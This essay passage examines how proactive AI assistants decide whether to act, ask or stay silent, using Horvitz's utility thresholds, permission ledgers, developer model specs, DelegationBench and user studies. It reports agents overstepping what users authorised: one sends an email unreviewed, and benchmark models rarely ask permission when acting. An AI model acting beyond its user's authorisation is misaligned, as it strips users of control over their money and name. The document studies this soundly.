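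A further practical objection is that the user can't tell a system that will always guess right from one that has guessed right so far. The wolf classifier also had a perfect record until someone considered huskies in snow. In actual products, the power to refuse protects the user against a wrong guess, so lacking it matters even while the system's record is good.

### People who preferred services that reduced their sense of control

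Barkhuus and Dey (2003), in *Is Context-Aware Computing Taking Control away from the User?*, studied how much control users feel they have at three levels of automation in mobile services. With personalization, users choose the settings. For example, they might set a phone to silent before a lecture. With passive context-awareness, the service detects the situation but leaves the decision to the user, so the phone might detect the lecture and offer to go silent. With active context-awareness, the service detects the situation and changes its own behavior, so the phone might go silent without asking.

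In Barkhuus and Dey's study, people felt less in control as the services became more autonomous, but they still preferred both context-aware levels to personalisation. Barkhuus and Dey concluded that people will accept a lot of autonomy as long as a service's usefulness outweighs the loss of control. Participants judged services that hadn't yet been prototyped, so the study doesn't show how people would feel after a working service had made a serious mistake. It also measured how in control participants felt, which doesn't establish how much control they would actually have lost.

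People don't always feel a loss of control when a system acts on its own. *Context-Aware Telephony and Its Users* reports a feasibility study in which people were willing to let a phone configure itself and did not feel they had lost control. The task may explain some of the difference. Phone owners often forget to change their settings when their situation changes, so automatic configuration takes over a chore they were doing badly. A wrong setting is also easy to correct. Neither study supports the assumption that users always want as much control as possible.

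### Regret after a good result

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied what happens when an agent takes an action that can't be undone. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech were given five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5 and described the most confusing or risky aspect.

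| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected in their comments that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, although most considered the email itself adequate or good. Their wish to be asked first was significantly stronger for the email than for any other task. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which users regret that the agent acted beyond what they would have authorised, even if it made no error.

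The argument from permission doesn't fully explain this regret, because sending the email was part of the task. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it, but still wanted to review it first in case some detail needed adding or removing. The students had authorised an email to the professor but hadn't seen the text before it went out in their name. In terms of the four conditions, they lacked knowledge while they could still have changed the email.

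Knowing what the agent had done also mattered when the action was harmless. In the planning task, the agent saved the schedule as a file without telling the students, and eight of the 20 described being surprised, even though they could have deleted the file in seconds.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than whenever the stakes are high. The assignment check was their highest-stakes task, yet few students wanted the agent to ask first. In that task, the agent only identified the right file and left the student to verify it, whereas in the email task it acted on the outside world. The two tasks differ in several ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't say which difference was decisive.

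The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been with the email itself. All the students did the tasks in the same order, and the researchers had asked them to name something confusing or risky, which invites complaints. But the students objected even though they knew that no real professor would receive the message, and Pochampally and colleagues expect stronger reactions when the consequences are real.

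The students didn't want to approve everything. For the four other tasks, their average rating for wanting the agent to ask first was below the midpoint of the scale. The 20 students were chosen from a screening survey of 64, in which 42% were comfortable sharing control with a system and 33% preferred mostly manual control with occasional help. Only 6% preferred to delegate fully, and 5% wanted full manual control. After the session, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. They had used the agent for less than an hour, which is too short to find out how many such prompts they would keep reading.

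## When a system should act, ask or stay silent

The students who used OpenClaw wanted it to ask before sending an email, but mostly did not want it to ask before comparing internship offers. To build that distinction into a system, a designer needs a way to decide when a question is worth asking. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats this decision as a calculation of benefits and drawbacks under uncertainty.

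### The expected-utility rule

The calculation starts with a goal the user may have, such as getting a seat on the 20:45 flight. The system uses its evidence to estimate the probability *p* that the user has this goal. It also needs a utility for each possible outcome, a number for how good that outcome is for the user. If the system can only act or do nothing, there are four outcomes, because in either case the user may or may not have the goal.

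The expected utility of an option is the average of its two utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

- acting: *p* × (utility of acting if the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of acting if the user doesn't)
- doing nothing: *p* × (utility of doing nothing if the user wants the action) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of doing nothing if the user doesn't)

When *p* is 0, doing nothing is better, since acting could only get in the way. When *p* is 1, acting is better, provided the help is worth having. Each expected utility changes in a straight line as *p* rises, so the two lines cross once. Horvitz calls the crossing point *p\**, and the system should act only when *p* is above it. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *p* gives:

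*p\** = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Harm here means how much worse an unwanted action is for the user than doing nothing, and benefit means how much better a wanted action is. If the two are equal, the system should act whenever the user is more likely than not to want the action. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the system needs to be 90% sure the user wants the action before acting.

Horvitz then adds a third option, asking the user, which has one utility if the user wants the action and another if they don't. An unneeded question is typically less bad than an unwanted action, but if the user does want the action, being asked first is typically a little worse than having it done at once. Asking therefore tends to be the best option when *p* is in the middle. This gives two thresholds, one between silence and asking and another between asking and acting. The same formula gives each threshold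 if "harm" and "benefit" compare the two options on either side of it.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. The system should act at a lower probability when the user is in a hurry, because the user then loses more if it fails to help. It should wait for a higher probability when the user is concentrating on other work, because an unwanted window is then more disruptive.

### LookOut

Horvitz tried this idea in LookOut, an assistant for the mail and calendar program Microsoft Outlook. Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to look at their calendar or schedule an appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier that Horvitz initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then stayed silent, asked whether the user wanted help, or went ahead.

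If LookOut went ahead, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. It interpreted "tomorrow" in a message sent yesterday as today. When it couldn't identify a particular time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month. Horvitz recommends such partial help when a system is uncertain, because a smaller but correct step saves the user from having to undo a bad guess.

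Users could set the utilities or set the two thresholds directly. They could also turn off automatic help and start LookOut by clicking an icon. In one mode, an animated character asked questions aloud, and if the user didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer for an answer when the estimated probability was higher.

LookOut also delayed its offers until the user had probably finished reading. Horvitz had timed how long several people spent on a message before turning to the calendar, and found that the time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off. He reports no test of whether LookOut's decisions left people better off than an ordinary calendar button would have.

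The rule was tried out in LookOut, where an unwanted action did little harm. LookOut opened a window and left the user to save the appointment, so dismissing a mistake took only a glance and a click. A current agent that acts on a wrong guess may spend money or write to somebody's employer.

### The cancelled flight in numbers

Applying the rule to the cancelled flight requires assigning numbers to the outcomes. The numbers below are invented and assume a refundable fare and a user who is free to answer.

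| Option at 14:05 | User wants the booking | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Book the 20:45 | 100 | 0 |
| Ask first | 85 | 80 |
| Do nothing | 40 | 100 |

Doing nothing is ideal if the user has decided to stay at home. It still scores 40 if the user wants to travel, because they may find a seat themselves later. Asking loses 15 or 20 points because it disturbs the user and causes a delay.

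Compared with staying silent, the harm of an unneeded question is 100 − 80 = 20 and the benefit of a needed one is 85 − 40 = 45, so the lower threshold is 20 ÷ (20 + 45), or 0.31. Compared with asking, the harm of an unwanted booking is 80 − 0 = 80 and the benefit of a wanted one is 100 − 85 = 15, so the upper threshold is 80 ÷ (80 + 15), or 0.84. The assistant should stay silent below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.84, and book above 0.84.

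Suppose the fare is non-refundable, which makes an unwanted booking much worse and lowers its utility from 0 to −300. (Horvitz puts utilities on a scale from zero to one, but only the relative sizes of the differences affect the thresholds.) The upper threshold rises to 380 ÷ 395, or 0.96, while the lower one does not change.

The user in the example is in a meeting, however, so a question at 14:05 is more disruptive. If the utilities of asking drop to 70 and 60, asking is worthwhile only within a narrow range when the fare is refundable.

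| Situation | Stay silent below | Ask between | Book above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable fare, user free | 0.31 | 0.31 and 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Non-refundable fare, user free | 0.31 | 0.31 and 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Refundable fare, user in a meeting | 0.57 | 0.57 and 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Non-refundable fare, user in a meeting | 0.57 | 0.57 and 0.92 | 0.92 |

The meeting makes the assistant slower to ask, as one would hope, but it also lowers the probability threshold for spending the user's money from 0.84 to 0.67. LookOut's actions interrupted the user, so a busy user was protected against unwanted ones. Buying a ticket doesn't interrupt anyone, so an assistant that tries hard not to disturb its user will buy more tickets without asking.

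Assume, as before, that the user wants the ticket on 90 of every 100 similar afternoons. If the fare is refundable, the rule favours booking every time and accepting ten unwanted tickets, even when the user is free to answer. If the fare is non-refundable, the assistant should ask, even during the meeting.

The assistant could also wait until 15:30 and ask then. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on proactive systems, treats silence as a choice that keeps later choices open, so its value includes the chance to ask or act afterwards. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the seats sell out during the meeting, and that the assistant says nothing if they do. Waiting and then asking is worth 80.5 if the user wants the booking and 82 if not, which is better than interrupting the meeting at any value of *p*. With a refundable fare, it is also better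 than booking at once unless *p* is above 0.81. Buying without asking seemed attractive mostly because the earlier comparison included only what the assistant could do at 14:05.

The assistant may also be able to find out more without disturbing anyone. *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Horvitz, 2007) mentions additional sensing, as well as dialogue, as a reason for a system to pause. Here the assistant could check whether somebody has added a video link to the Lisbon meeting.

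### Guessed utilities and unreliable probabilities

The thresholds are less precise than they look because they depend on guesses. If an unneeded question has a utility of 90 instead of 80, the assistant starts asking at 0.18 instead of 0.31, and few people could say which utility describes them better. Researchers can measure part of the harm an interruption does, but somebody still has to weigh that harm against the price of an unwanted ticket. The utilities of asking also assume that the user reads the question before answering it.

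Whoever sets the penalty for asking a question largely decides how often the assistant asks. A company that wants its product to feel effortless has a reason to set that penalty high. If the company took another five points off both utilities for the user in the meeting, the assistant would never ask about a refundable fare, and would buy the ticket whenever *p* was above 0.625. LookOut gave users some protection against this by letting them set the thresholds directly, so they could demand more certainty without thinking about utilities.

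The probability may be wrong too. A system's estimates are calibrated if the user has the goal in about 90% of the cases to which it assigns 0.9. An overconfident system acts when it should ask. An assistant that estimates 0.9 when the true probability is 0.75 will book the refundable ticket for a user who is free to answer, although a question would have been worth about nine points more. The same mistake loses more points with a non-refundable fare, where an estimate of 0.97 when the true probability is 0.9 leads the assistant to choose a booking worth 60 over a question worth 84.5.

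Feedback only partly corrects these errors. Tang and colleagues point out that a system can record the rejection of a poor suggestion, but when it stays silent it can't observe whether the user needed help. LookOut got round this for scheduling because a user who needed the calendar would open it anyway, and LookOut then counted the message as relevant. But an assistant that stays silent about a flight may never detect that its user wanted the 20:45, particularly if the user rebooks by telephone.

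### Permission before utility

The rule also leaves out permission, however good its estimates are. When *p* reaches 1, it selects booking without asking, because 100 is more than 85, even if the user has never allowed the assistant to buy anything.

Tang and colleagues argue that a large enough benefit should not outweigh the need for permission, so they make permission a condition that an action must meet before the system compares any utilities. Subtracting points for acting without permission would not always prevent the problem. A penalty of 20 would be enough to stop the assistant from buying the ticket in this example. But if the trip were so important that booking at once was worth 200 and asking was worth 150, the assistant would still buy the ticket, because booking would be worth 180 after the penalty.

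In their framework, the system keeps its beliefs about the user apart from a permission ledger, a record of what the user has authorised, on which objects, for what purpose and until when. Habits, hints and accepted suggestions can change the beliefs. Only a verified event can change the ledger, such as the user giving consent, changing its scope or withdrawing it. The system then chooses in stages:

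1. It discards every action that the ledger doesn't permit. Silence always remains.
2. It discards every action whose chance of causing a severe loss is above a set limit, even if the user has authorised it.
3. It picks the most valuable action from those that are left.

If the user has connected a mailbox and a calendar but authorised no purchases, the first stage rules out booking. The assistant can still ask for permission, so it chooses between asking and staying silent. If the user is free to answer, it asks whenever *p* is above 0.31, even at 0.99. Horvitz's rule is the special case in which only the probability that the user wants help varies and everything else, including permission, is fixed.

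The framework also explains why clarifying questions and requests for permission should be treated separately. A clarifying question is useful only while the answer could change the system's beliefs. A request for permission can be useful even when the system is certain what the user wants, because the answer changes the ledger. A system that uses *p* alone to decide whether to ask will therefore stop requesting permission once its guesses become good.

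Tang and colleagues offer the framework as a way to analyse systems, and don't assume that existing products perform these calculations. The framework also shifts some of the difficulty to deciding what the user has permitted. If the user has said "Make sure I'm in Lisbon for the nine o'clock meeting", somebody has to decide whether the ledger now contains permission to buy a ticket. Requiring an explicit entry for every purchase would rule out implied authority, such as a delivery driver's authority to buy petrol. Inferring permission from the sentence means guessing again, this time about what the user's words allowed.

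### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers of language models mostly guide their models on such cases in prose. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT Agent, the company added two principles for models that act in the world and summarised them in its *Model Release Notes*.

The first principle is to act within an agreed scope of autonomy. OpenAI compares the assistant to a consultant working under a contract that defines the job. The assistant may act only if the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the permitted actions, the subgoals and the costs. The second principle concerns side effects. The assistant should take as few steps as possible that can't be undone, tell the user about any it does take, choose methods the user can reverse where it has a choice, and cause little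 disruption. The October revision of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also lists controlling side effects among the ways to limit the damage from an assistant's mistakes, along with expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 revision mentions no change to the two principles.

The first principle serves the same purpose as the permission ledger, and the second resembles the calculation of harm. In the flight example, an assistant following both would need some agreement about the cost before it bought anything, and would choose a refundable fare over an otherwise similar non-refundable one. Unlike Tang and colleagues, OpenAI accepts implicit agreement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that agents should fill in the details of incomplete instructions themselves while carefully controlling side effects.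 The model then has to decide what counts as a detail. Choosing an aisle seat surely does, but choosing an airport an hour further from the meeting may not.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, describes the character and behavior it wants from its Claude models. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation and can lead to poor results when a model follows them rigidly. It accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder for a manipulator to get around, so it thinks they make most sense where errors would be very serious, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

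Spending a user's money plausibly meets all three conditions, which fits Claude Duet's fixed rule on payments. For smaller steps, such as telling colleagues about a late arrival, the constitution's general approach would leave more to the model's judgment of what this user would want.

Anthropic also gives high priority to human oversight. Claude shouldn't undermine people with the appropriate authority when they act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop an action. But Anthropic says supporting oversight doesn't mean doing whatever an individual user says. This oversight is mainly a safeguard against flaws in the model's values, so it only partly overlaps with a user's control over their own assistant.

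Both documents describe intended behavior, but models don't always follow it. In OpenAI's own evaluation, compliance with the whole Model Spec ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. These figures cover everything from tone to safety, so they don't show how often the models ask when they should.

### Testing permission and missing facts separately

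*DelegationBench*, published in October 2026 by Shiva Pochampally, the lead researcher on the student study, tests that decision directly. Its 156 short scenarios each contain an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

Asking for a fact and asking for permission can sound alike but solve different problems. If the user says to archive the final report and two files have that name, the agent has permission to move a file but doesn't know which one. If the user says to clean up the downloads folder and the agent proposes to delete an image permanently, it knows which file it means, but the user may not have agreed to a permanent deletion. A benchmark that counts both as "asking" can't show which problem a model fails to notice.

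All ten models asked for the missing fact every time (600 out of 600) in the 12 scenarios that Pochampally had designed to lack one, but they had much more trouble with permission.

A later part of the study shows that the two kinds of question also need different answers. When an agent stopped to ask something, the researchers replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent went ahead in 117 of 120 cases after a plain request for permission, but in only 65% of cases after offering a choice between alternatives and a third after asking about timing. "Yes" doesn't answer "now or this evening?", so a product that offers only an approve button for every question will sometimes leave both the agent and the user stuck.

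The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in only one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see it. In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting called Project Sync to 3 pm. One user has asked for this, while the other has only asked the system to check tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report back.

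Three computer science students labelled all the scenarios, and Pochampally compared the models with their majority view. Each model answered every scenario five times, for 7,800 answers in total. Agreement ranged from 50.6% for GPT-OSS-20B to 73.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A model that always asked for permission would have agreed with the majority 47.7% of the time.

These scores are a poor guide to good judgment. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looks for certain phrases and risky-sounding words and ignores what the user requested. It agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of them. He wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so it isn't a serious competitor to the models, but it shows that a system can score well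 while ignoring the differences that should matter.

The students didn't agree closely. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.54 on whether the agent should act and 0.44 on which of the four responses it should give. In seven scenarios, no response had a majority. Three technically trained students are a very small group, but if even they differ this much, no single setting for when to ask is likely to suit everybody.

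The students also gave less weight than the models to whether the user had requested the action. Without a request, the models became 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to act, while the share of the students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. In 8 of the 12 pairs about scope, the majority still favoured acting. For example, they would have let the agent move Project Sync for a user who had asked only to hear about conflicts.

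The students' answers could mean that people allow a helper to do more than a strict record of permissions would, but the students were judging somebody else's calendar and had nothing to lose. The OpenClaw users had their own names on the email. Only the user can give permission, so a third person's view that an action seems fine is weak evidence that the user agreed to it.

The models were also 17 to 63 points less willing to act when the action was irreversible, the direction Horvitz's rule would predict. Higher stakes had an effect of 0 to 65 points. On review, Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs for these two features also changed something else, so the exact sizes of the effects are unreliable. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference.

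### Asking less when acting

In the main test, the models judged proposed actions. Pochampally then gave them 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, without showing them the proposed actions. The models could ask the user a question at any point. The table shows how often each model chose to ask for permission when judging, and how often its run ended with a question to the user when acting.

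| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0% | 0.4% |

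Every model asked less often when it was acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had agreed with the students most often, went from asking in almost half of the scenarios to about one in 24. A company that chose a model for its careful answers in the first test could end up with one of the agents that asked least often in the second.

The comparison doesn't isolate the cause. When acting, the models had to construct the action themselves and answer in a different format, and the prompt didn't mention permission. Much of the caution in the first test may have come simply from listing "ask for permission" as one of four options. Wording and format had large effects even when the models were only making judgments. Changing a question's format changed how often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act by up to 52.5 points, though the largest change for Claude Opus 4.8 was 4.2 points.

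An agent that acts without asking is not always overreaching, either. One that constructs its own action might put a file in the bin instead of deleting it permanently, and so have less need to ask. But safer substitutes were rare in the cases the researchers could check. Two reviewers examined a sample of the cases in which a model had called the proposed tool, and estimated that it had carried out the proposed action in about 95% of them.

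The models did far better when given written limits. Pochampally gave three of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, cases in which a stated policy settled whether to act or ask. With policies in ordinary language, their accuracy ranged from 97.3% to 100%, averaged over cases that called for acting and cases that called for asking. In all six errors, the models asked when they should have acted. They also decided correctly at all 17 decision points adapted from a retail customer service benchmark.

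The result agrees with Qu and colleagues' finding that coding agents overreached less when the user's limits were in the prompt. It gives designers a reason to get explicit limits from users wherever they can, instead of relying on a model to infer them. However, the cases were synthetic, and each policy covered the decision the agent had to make. A user who writes "never spend more than €250 without asking" has not said whether the agent may buy a €240 ticket that can't be refunded, so the agent must still judge what the user would have allowed.

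## Unobtrusiveness and notification

Even an agent with clear written limits has to keep its user informed. But every notification, even one that seems minor, takes some of the user's attention.

### Quiet but noticeable

A message is unobtrusive if it demands little attention when it arrives. An action is invisible if nothing the user normally looks at reveals it. Neither disturbs the user, so a designer who tries to be unobtrusive can easily make the system's actions invisible. If the assistant rebooks the cancelled flight silently and shows the new departure in a different colour in the calendar, the change is unobtrusive, but the user will see it the next time they check the calendar. The rebooking would be invisible if its only trace were a line in a log.

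Some recent designs try to be both quiet and noticeable. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent for group conversations that can raise a hand and wait for permission to speak. Participants rated it 3.57 on average for "not intrusive" when it simply spoke and 4.70 when it raised a hand first. They always tried the hand-raising version second, so the higher rating may only reflect that they were getting used to the agent. The assistant in *LLAMAPIE* (2025) whispers into its wearer's earbuds during conversations with other people. Its design rules limit each whisper to three words and let the assistant repeat an ignored whisper at most twice.

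A signal can also be too quiet for its purpose. A coloured calendar entry is enough for a booking the user can cancel all week, but not for one they can cancel only within the hour.

### What an interruption costs

A message interrupts the user for longer than it takes to read. The user has to break off what they were doing, deal with the message, and then find their way back into the task. Researchers call the delay in that last stage resumption lag. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies in which programmers spent significant time rebuilding their train of thought after each interruption, and made more errors and became more frustrated as a result.

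Researchers can time how long people take over a message, count the messages they dismiss, or ask them how disrupted they felt. Pu and colleagues did all three with Codellaborator, a programming assistant they built on a 2023 version of GPT-4. Eighteen computer science students wrote small Python programs with three versions of it, in varying order, and had up to 30 minutes for each program:

- One version replied only when the student prompted it.
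- The second also sent messages and edited code on its own initiative, with no visible sign of where it was working.
- The third acted on its own initiative too, but showed its own cursor and a status bubble, and could attach conversations to particular lines of code.

On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated their sense of disruption at 1.56 for the version that only replied, 4.61 for the proactive version without a visible presence and 3.78 for the one with it. Both proactive versions were significantly more disruptive than the one that only replied. The difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant, so the ratings only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that the visible presence reduced disruption.

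Students spent an average of 34.5 seconds taking in each response from the version that only replied, and about 19 seconds with either proactive version. Pu and colleagues suggest that help is easier to absorb when it arrives at the right moment. But many proactive messages only acknowledged finished code, which may also explain the shorter times. Students did not finish their programs significantly faster with any version.

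The assistant acted unasked 398 times. Students used the help or replied in 53% of cases. In 12% they turned to look at what the assistant had done, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed it. In the remaining 35% they ignored the assistant or didn't notice it, and the researchers could not tell which.

### Waiting for a pause

Older research found that people mind interruptions less when their mental load is low or when they are between parts of a task. Codellaborator turned these findings into simple triggers. It could offer help after a student was idle for 30 seconds, finished a block of code, ran the program or pasted in several lines.

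Intervening at task boundaries worked fairly well. Students engaged with 73% of the interventions after a multi-line change and 67% of those after they ran the program. They ignored about half of those that came when they finished a block of code, often because the assistant only asked whether they needed more help.

Idleness was a poor trigger for interruptions. Students said that when they stopped typing for a long time they were usually thinking hard, and that they preferred to ask for help themselves if they couldn't solve the problem.

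The stage of work mattered too. Pu and colleagues report that the largest share of disruptions, 33%, came while students were implementing code they had planned, but that stage also accounted for 38% of all interactions, so it wasn't unusually disruptive. Debugging was much less disruptive, with 26% of interactions but only 7% of disruptions. Someone who has just seen an error message has already stopped work and probably wants to know what went wrong.

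People are better than software at telling when somebody is stuck, though they use more information. In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), human operators played the part of a writing assistant. They watched each writer's screen and face, listened to the writer think aloud, and took frowns and long pauses as signs of writer's block. A product could copy this method only by keeping a camera and microphone on its user, and many people would mind that more than a badly timed message.

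Waiting also has a limit. *FLUID* (2026), which evaluates systems that guide people through tasks, sets a time window for each intervention. The window opens after the user has finished speaking or at the first sign of need, and closes when the help is no longer useful. Help given outside the window scores zero. For the cancelled flight, the window opens at 14:05 and closes when the last seat is sold. If seats are likely to last until 16:00, the assistant can wait for the meeting to end at 15:30. If they are likely to sell out by 15:00, before the meeting ends, the assistant has to interrupt the meeting or risk losing the seat.

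### How often is too often

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared three proactive programming assistants with an ordinary chat assistant. Each of 65 students worked for 20 minutes with the chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of the proactive versions, assigned at random. All the assistants used GPT-4o.

The standard proactive version showed up to three suggestions at a time, each collapsed into a one-sentence summary that students could expand or ignore. It made no suggestions while they were typing and normally waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions, but responded immediately when their code produced an error. A second version could also preview its changes in the student's code. The third, "persistent" version waited only five seconds and showed up to five suggestions.

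| Version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| Standard with preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

The persistent version improved students' results about as much as the version with previews, yet fewer than half of the students who used it preferred it to ordinary chat. Many called it distracting or annoying. Its users opened more suggestions per task than users of the standard version (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), though these differences were not statistically significant. A company that measured only output or clicks could easily miss how much the assistant annoyed people.

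In the persistent version, Chen and colleagues changed the waiting time, the number of suggestions, and the prompts that guided their content, so the drop in preference can't be attributed to timing alone. The comparison with ordinary chat has a similar problem, because the chat assistant couldn't see the student's code. Some of the improvement in test results may have come from letting the assistant see the code rather than from having it speak first.

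*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) separates the effect of timing from that of content better than earlier work. It holds the content of a contribution to a group chat fixed and uses participants' judgments to evaluate when it should appear. A badly timed message in a group also distracts several people at once.

### Two generations of research

*When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An's survey of work up to 2026, describes two bodies of research that developed almost without citing each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers developed careful ways to estimate how much an interruption would disrupt the user, but the systems of the time could do little once they had the user's attention. The agents of 2024 to 2026 can do much more, but their designers have rediscovered only parts of the earlier work on interruptions.

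One research group penalizes false alarms, while others consider mental load, socially awkward interruptions or the amount of computation required. *PRISM*, by Fu, Tan and colleagues, combines several of these factors. Before starting any slow, computationally intensive reasoning, its agent estimates how likely the user is to need help and to accept it. The agent stays silent when nothing seems to be wrong.

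The survey organises both literatures around a rule close to Horvitz's and identifies evaluation as the main obstacle to applying it. Health apps can randomly decide whether to send a prompt at a given moment, then check an agreed short-term outcome, such as how much the person walks in the next half hour. General assistants have no comparable measure. If an assistant interrupts the meeting at 14:05 and the user books the flight, the booking doesn't show whether a message at 15:30 would have been better.

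### Notices before, during and after an action

Suppose the user has agreed in advance that the assistant may rebook cancelled flights, as long as it tells them. The assistant can notify the user at three points.

| Notice | On the cancelled flight | What the user can still change | If the user doesn't read it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with time to veto | It will book the 20:45 at 14:30 unless the user objects | Whether to book, and which flight | It buys the ticket |
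| During | It has booked the 20:45 and is about to email the people in Lisbon | The email, but not the purchase | It sends the email |
| After | It has booked the 20:45 and sent the email | Only what the airline will refund or a second email can correct | The refund period may run out, or the user may buy a second seat |

Notifying the user before the system acts leaves them the most options, but the system then goes ahead if they don't reply, whereas a system that asks for confirmation does not. Suppose, as before, that the user wants the ticket on 90 of every 100 similar afternoons. Suppose also that they see half of the messages in time, whether or not they want the ticket, and always answer those correctly. With a veto window, the assistant buys all 90 wanted tickets and five unwanted ones, while asking for confirmation reduces this to 45 wanted tickets and no unwanted ones.

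A veto window therefore suits actions where missing the chance is worse than reversing a mistake. Five unwanted tickets are a nuisance if the fare is refundable, but if it isn't, they may be worse than 45 missed seats, particularly if the user can usually find another flight later.

The window must be long enough for the user to see the message and respond. A window from 14:05 to 14:30 falls entirely within the user's meeting, so the user has little real chance to veto the action. The assistant could instead set the deadline at 15:45, 15 minutes after the meeting ends, if the seats are likely to last until then. It could also check whether the user has opened the message, and keep the window open until they do or until waiting longer would probably lose the seat. It still needs a rule for messages that are unread at that point, and for an expensive action the safer rule is to do nothing.

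In Codellaborator, students sitting in front of the screen ignored or missed about a third of the assistant's unprompted actions. Most of those actions were minor, so people may well pay more attention to a message about their money. But a user who is driving, asleep or in a meeting is harder to reach than a student in a laboratory.

Nor does a veto window create permission, because a user who says nothing may simply not have looked.

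A notice during the work is most useful when the task has several steps and the later ones are harder to reverse. Codellaborator's cursor and status bubble gave this kind of notice continuously. Students rated their awareness of what the assistant was doing at 6.56 out of 7 when it only replied, 4.17 when it worked unseen and 5.44 when they could watch it. Only the difference between the first two ratings was statistically significant. Eight of the 18 students said the visible presence helped them follow the assistant's work, but four found it distracting. Several wanted the signal to match the importance of the action, and one suggested that a red underline would be enough for a corrected typing error.

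Notifying the user after the system acts disturbs them least, because the notice can wait until they are free, such as after a meeting. Even if the user can't reverse the action, the notice can prevent further harm. For example, if the system has bought a ticket, the notice can keep the user from buying a second one.

### Announcements that leave the choice open

An assistant's wording can make an announcement easier or harder to decline. In a home experiment reported in 2024, six people each spent about two and a half hours in a studio flat with what they believed was a proactive voice assistant. Design students in a control room watched them on camera and typed the assistant's words. The students could also control the lights, blinds, television and music. They started or extended conversations on their own initiative 180 times in total.

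The operators always asked before using a device, but the researchers had told them to respect the users' agency, so they might not have asked otherwise. The users wanted to be asked even when the assistant had guessed correctly. One was playing the guitar over background music when the assistant offered to turn the music down. He said the suggestion was exactly what he wanted, but he didn't want the assistant to change the volume without his permission.

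Users often declined or ignored offers they liked. A woman who refused to have the television turned off said later that she would welcome the same offer another time. A man who had already opened a window declined an offer of air conditioning, but was pleased to learn that the assistant could control it. This makes silence hard to interpret. When a user ignored an offer, Codellaborator waited longer before making the next one, which reduces interruptions but may also withhold help the user would want later. The 2024 researchers recommend asking a follow-up question instead, which resolves the doubt but adds another interruption.

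No user reported being annoyed, although each heard about 30 unprompted remarks. But the users were at leisure, and a human operator chose what to say to them. They also felt free to ignore the assistant because it was only a machine. In the programming experiments of 2025, language models replaced the human operators and people had work to finish. Too many suggestions clearly put them off.

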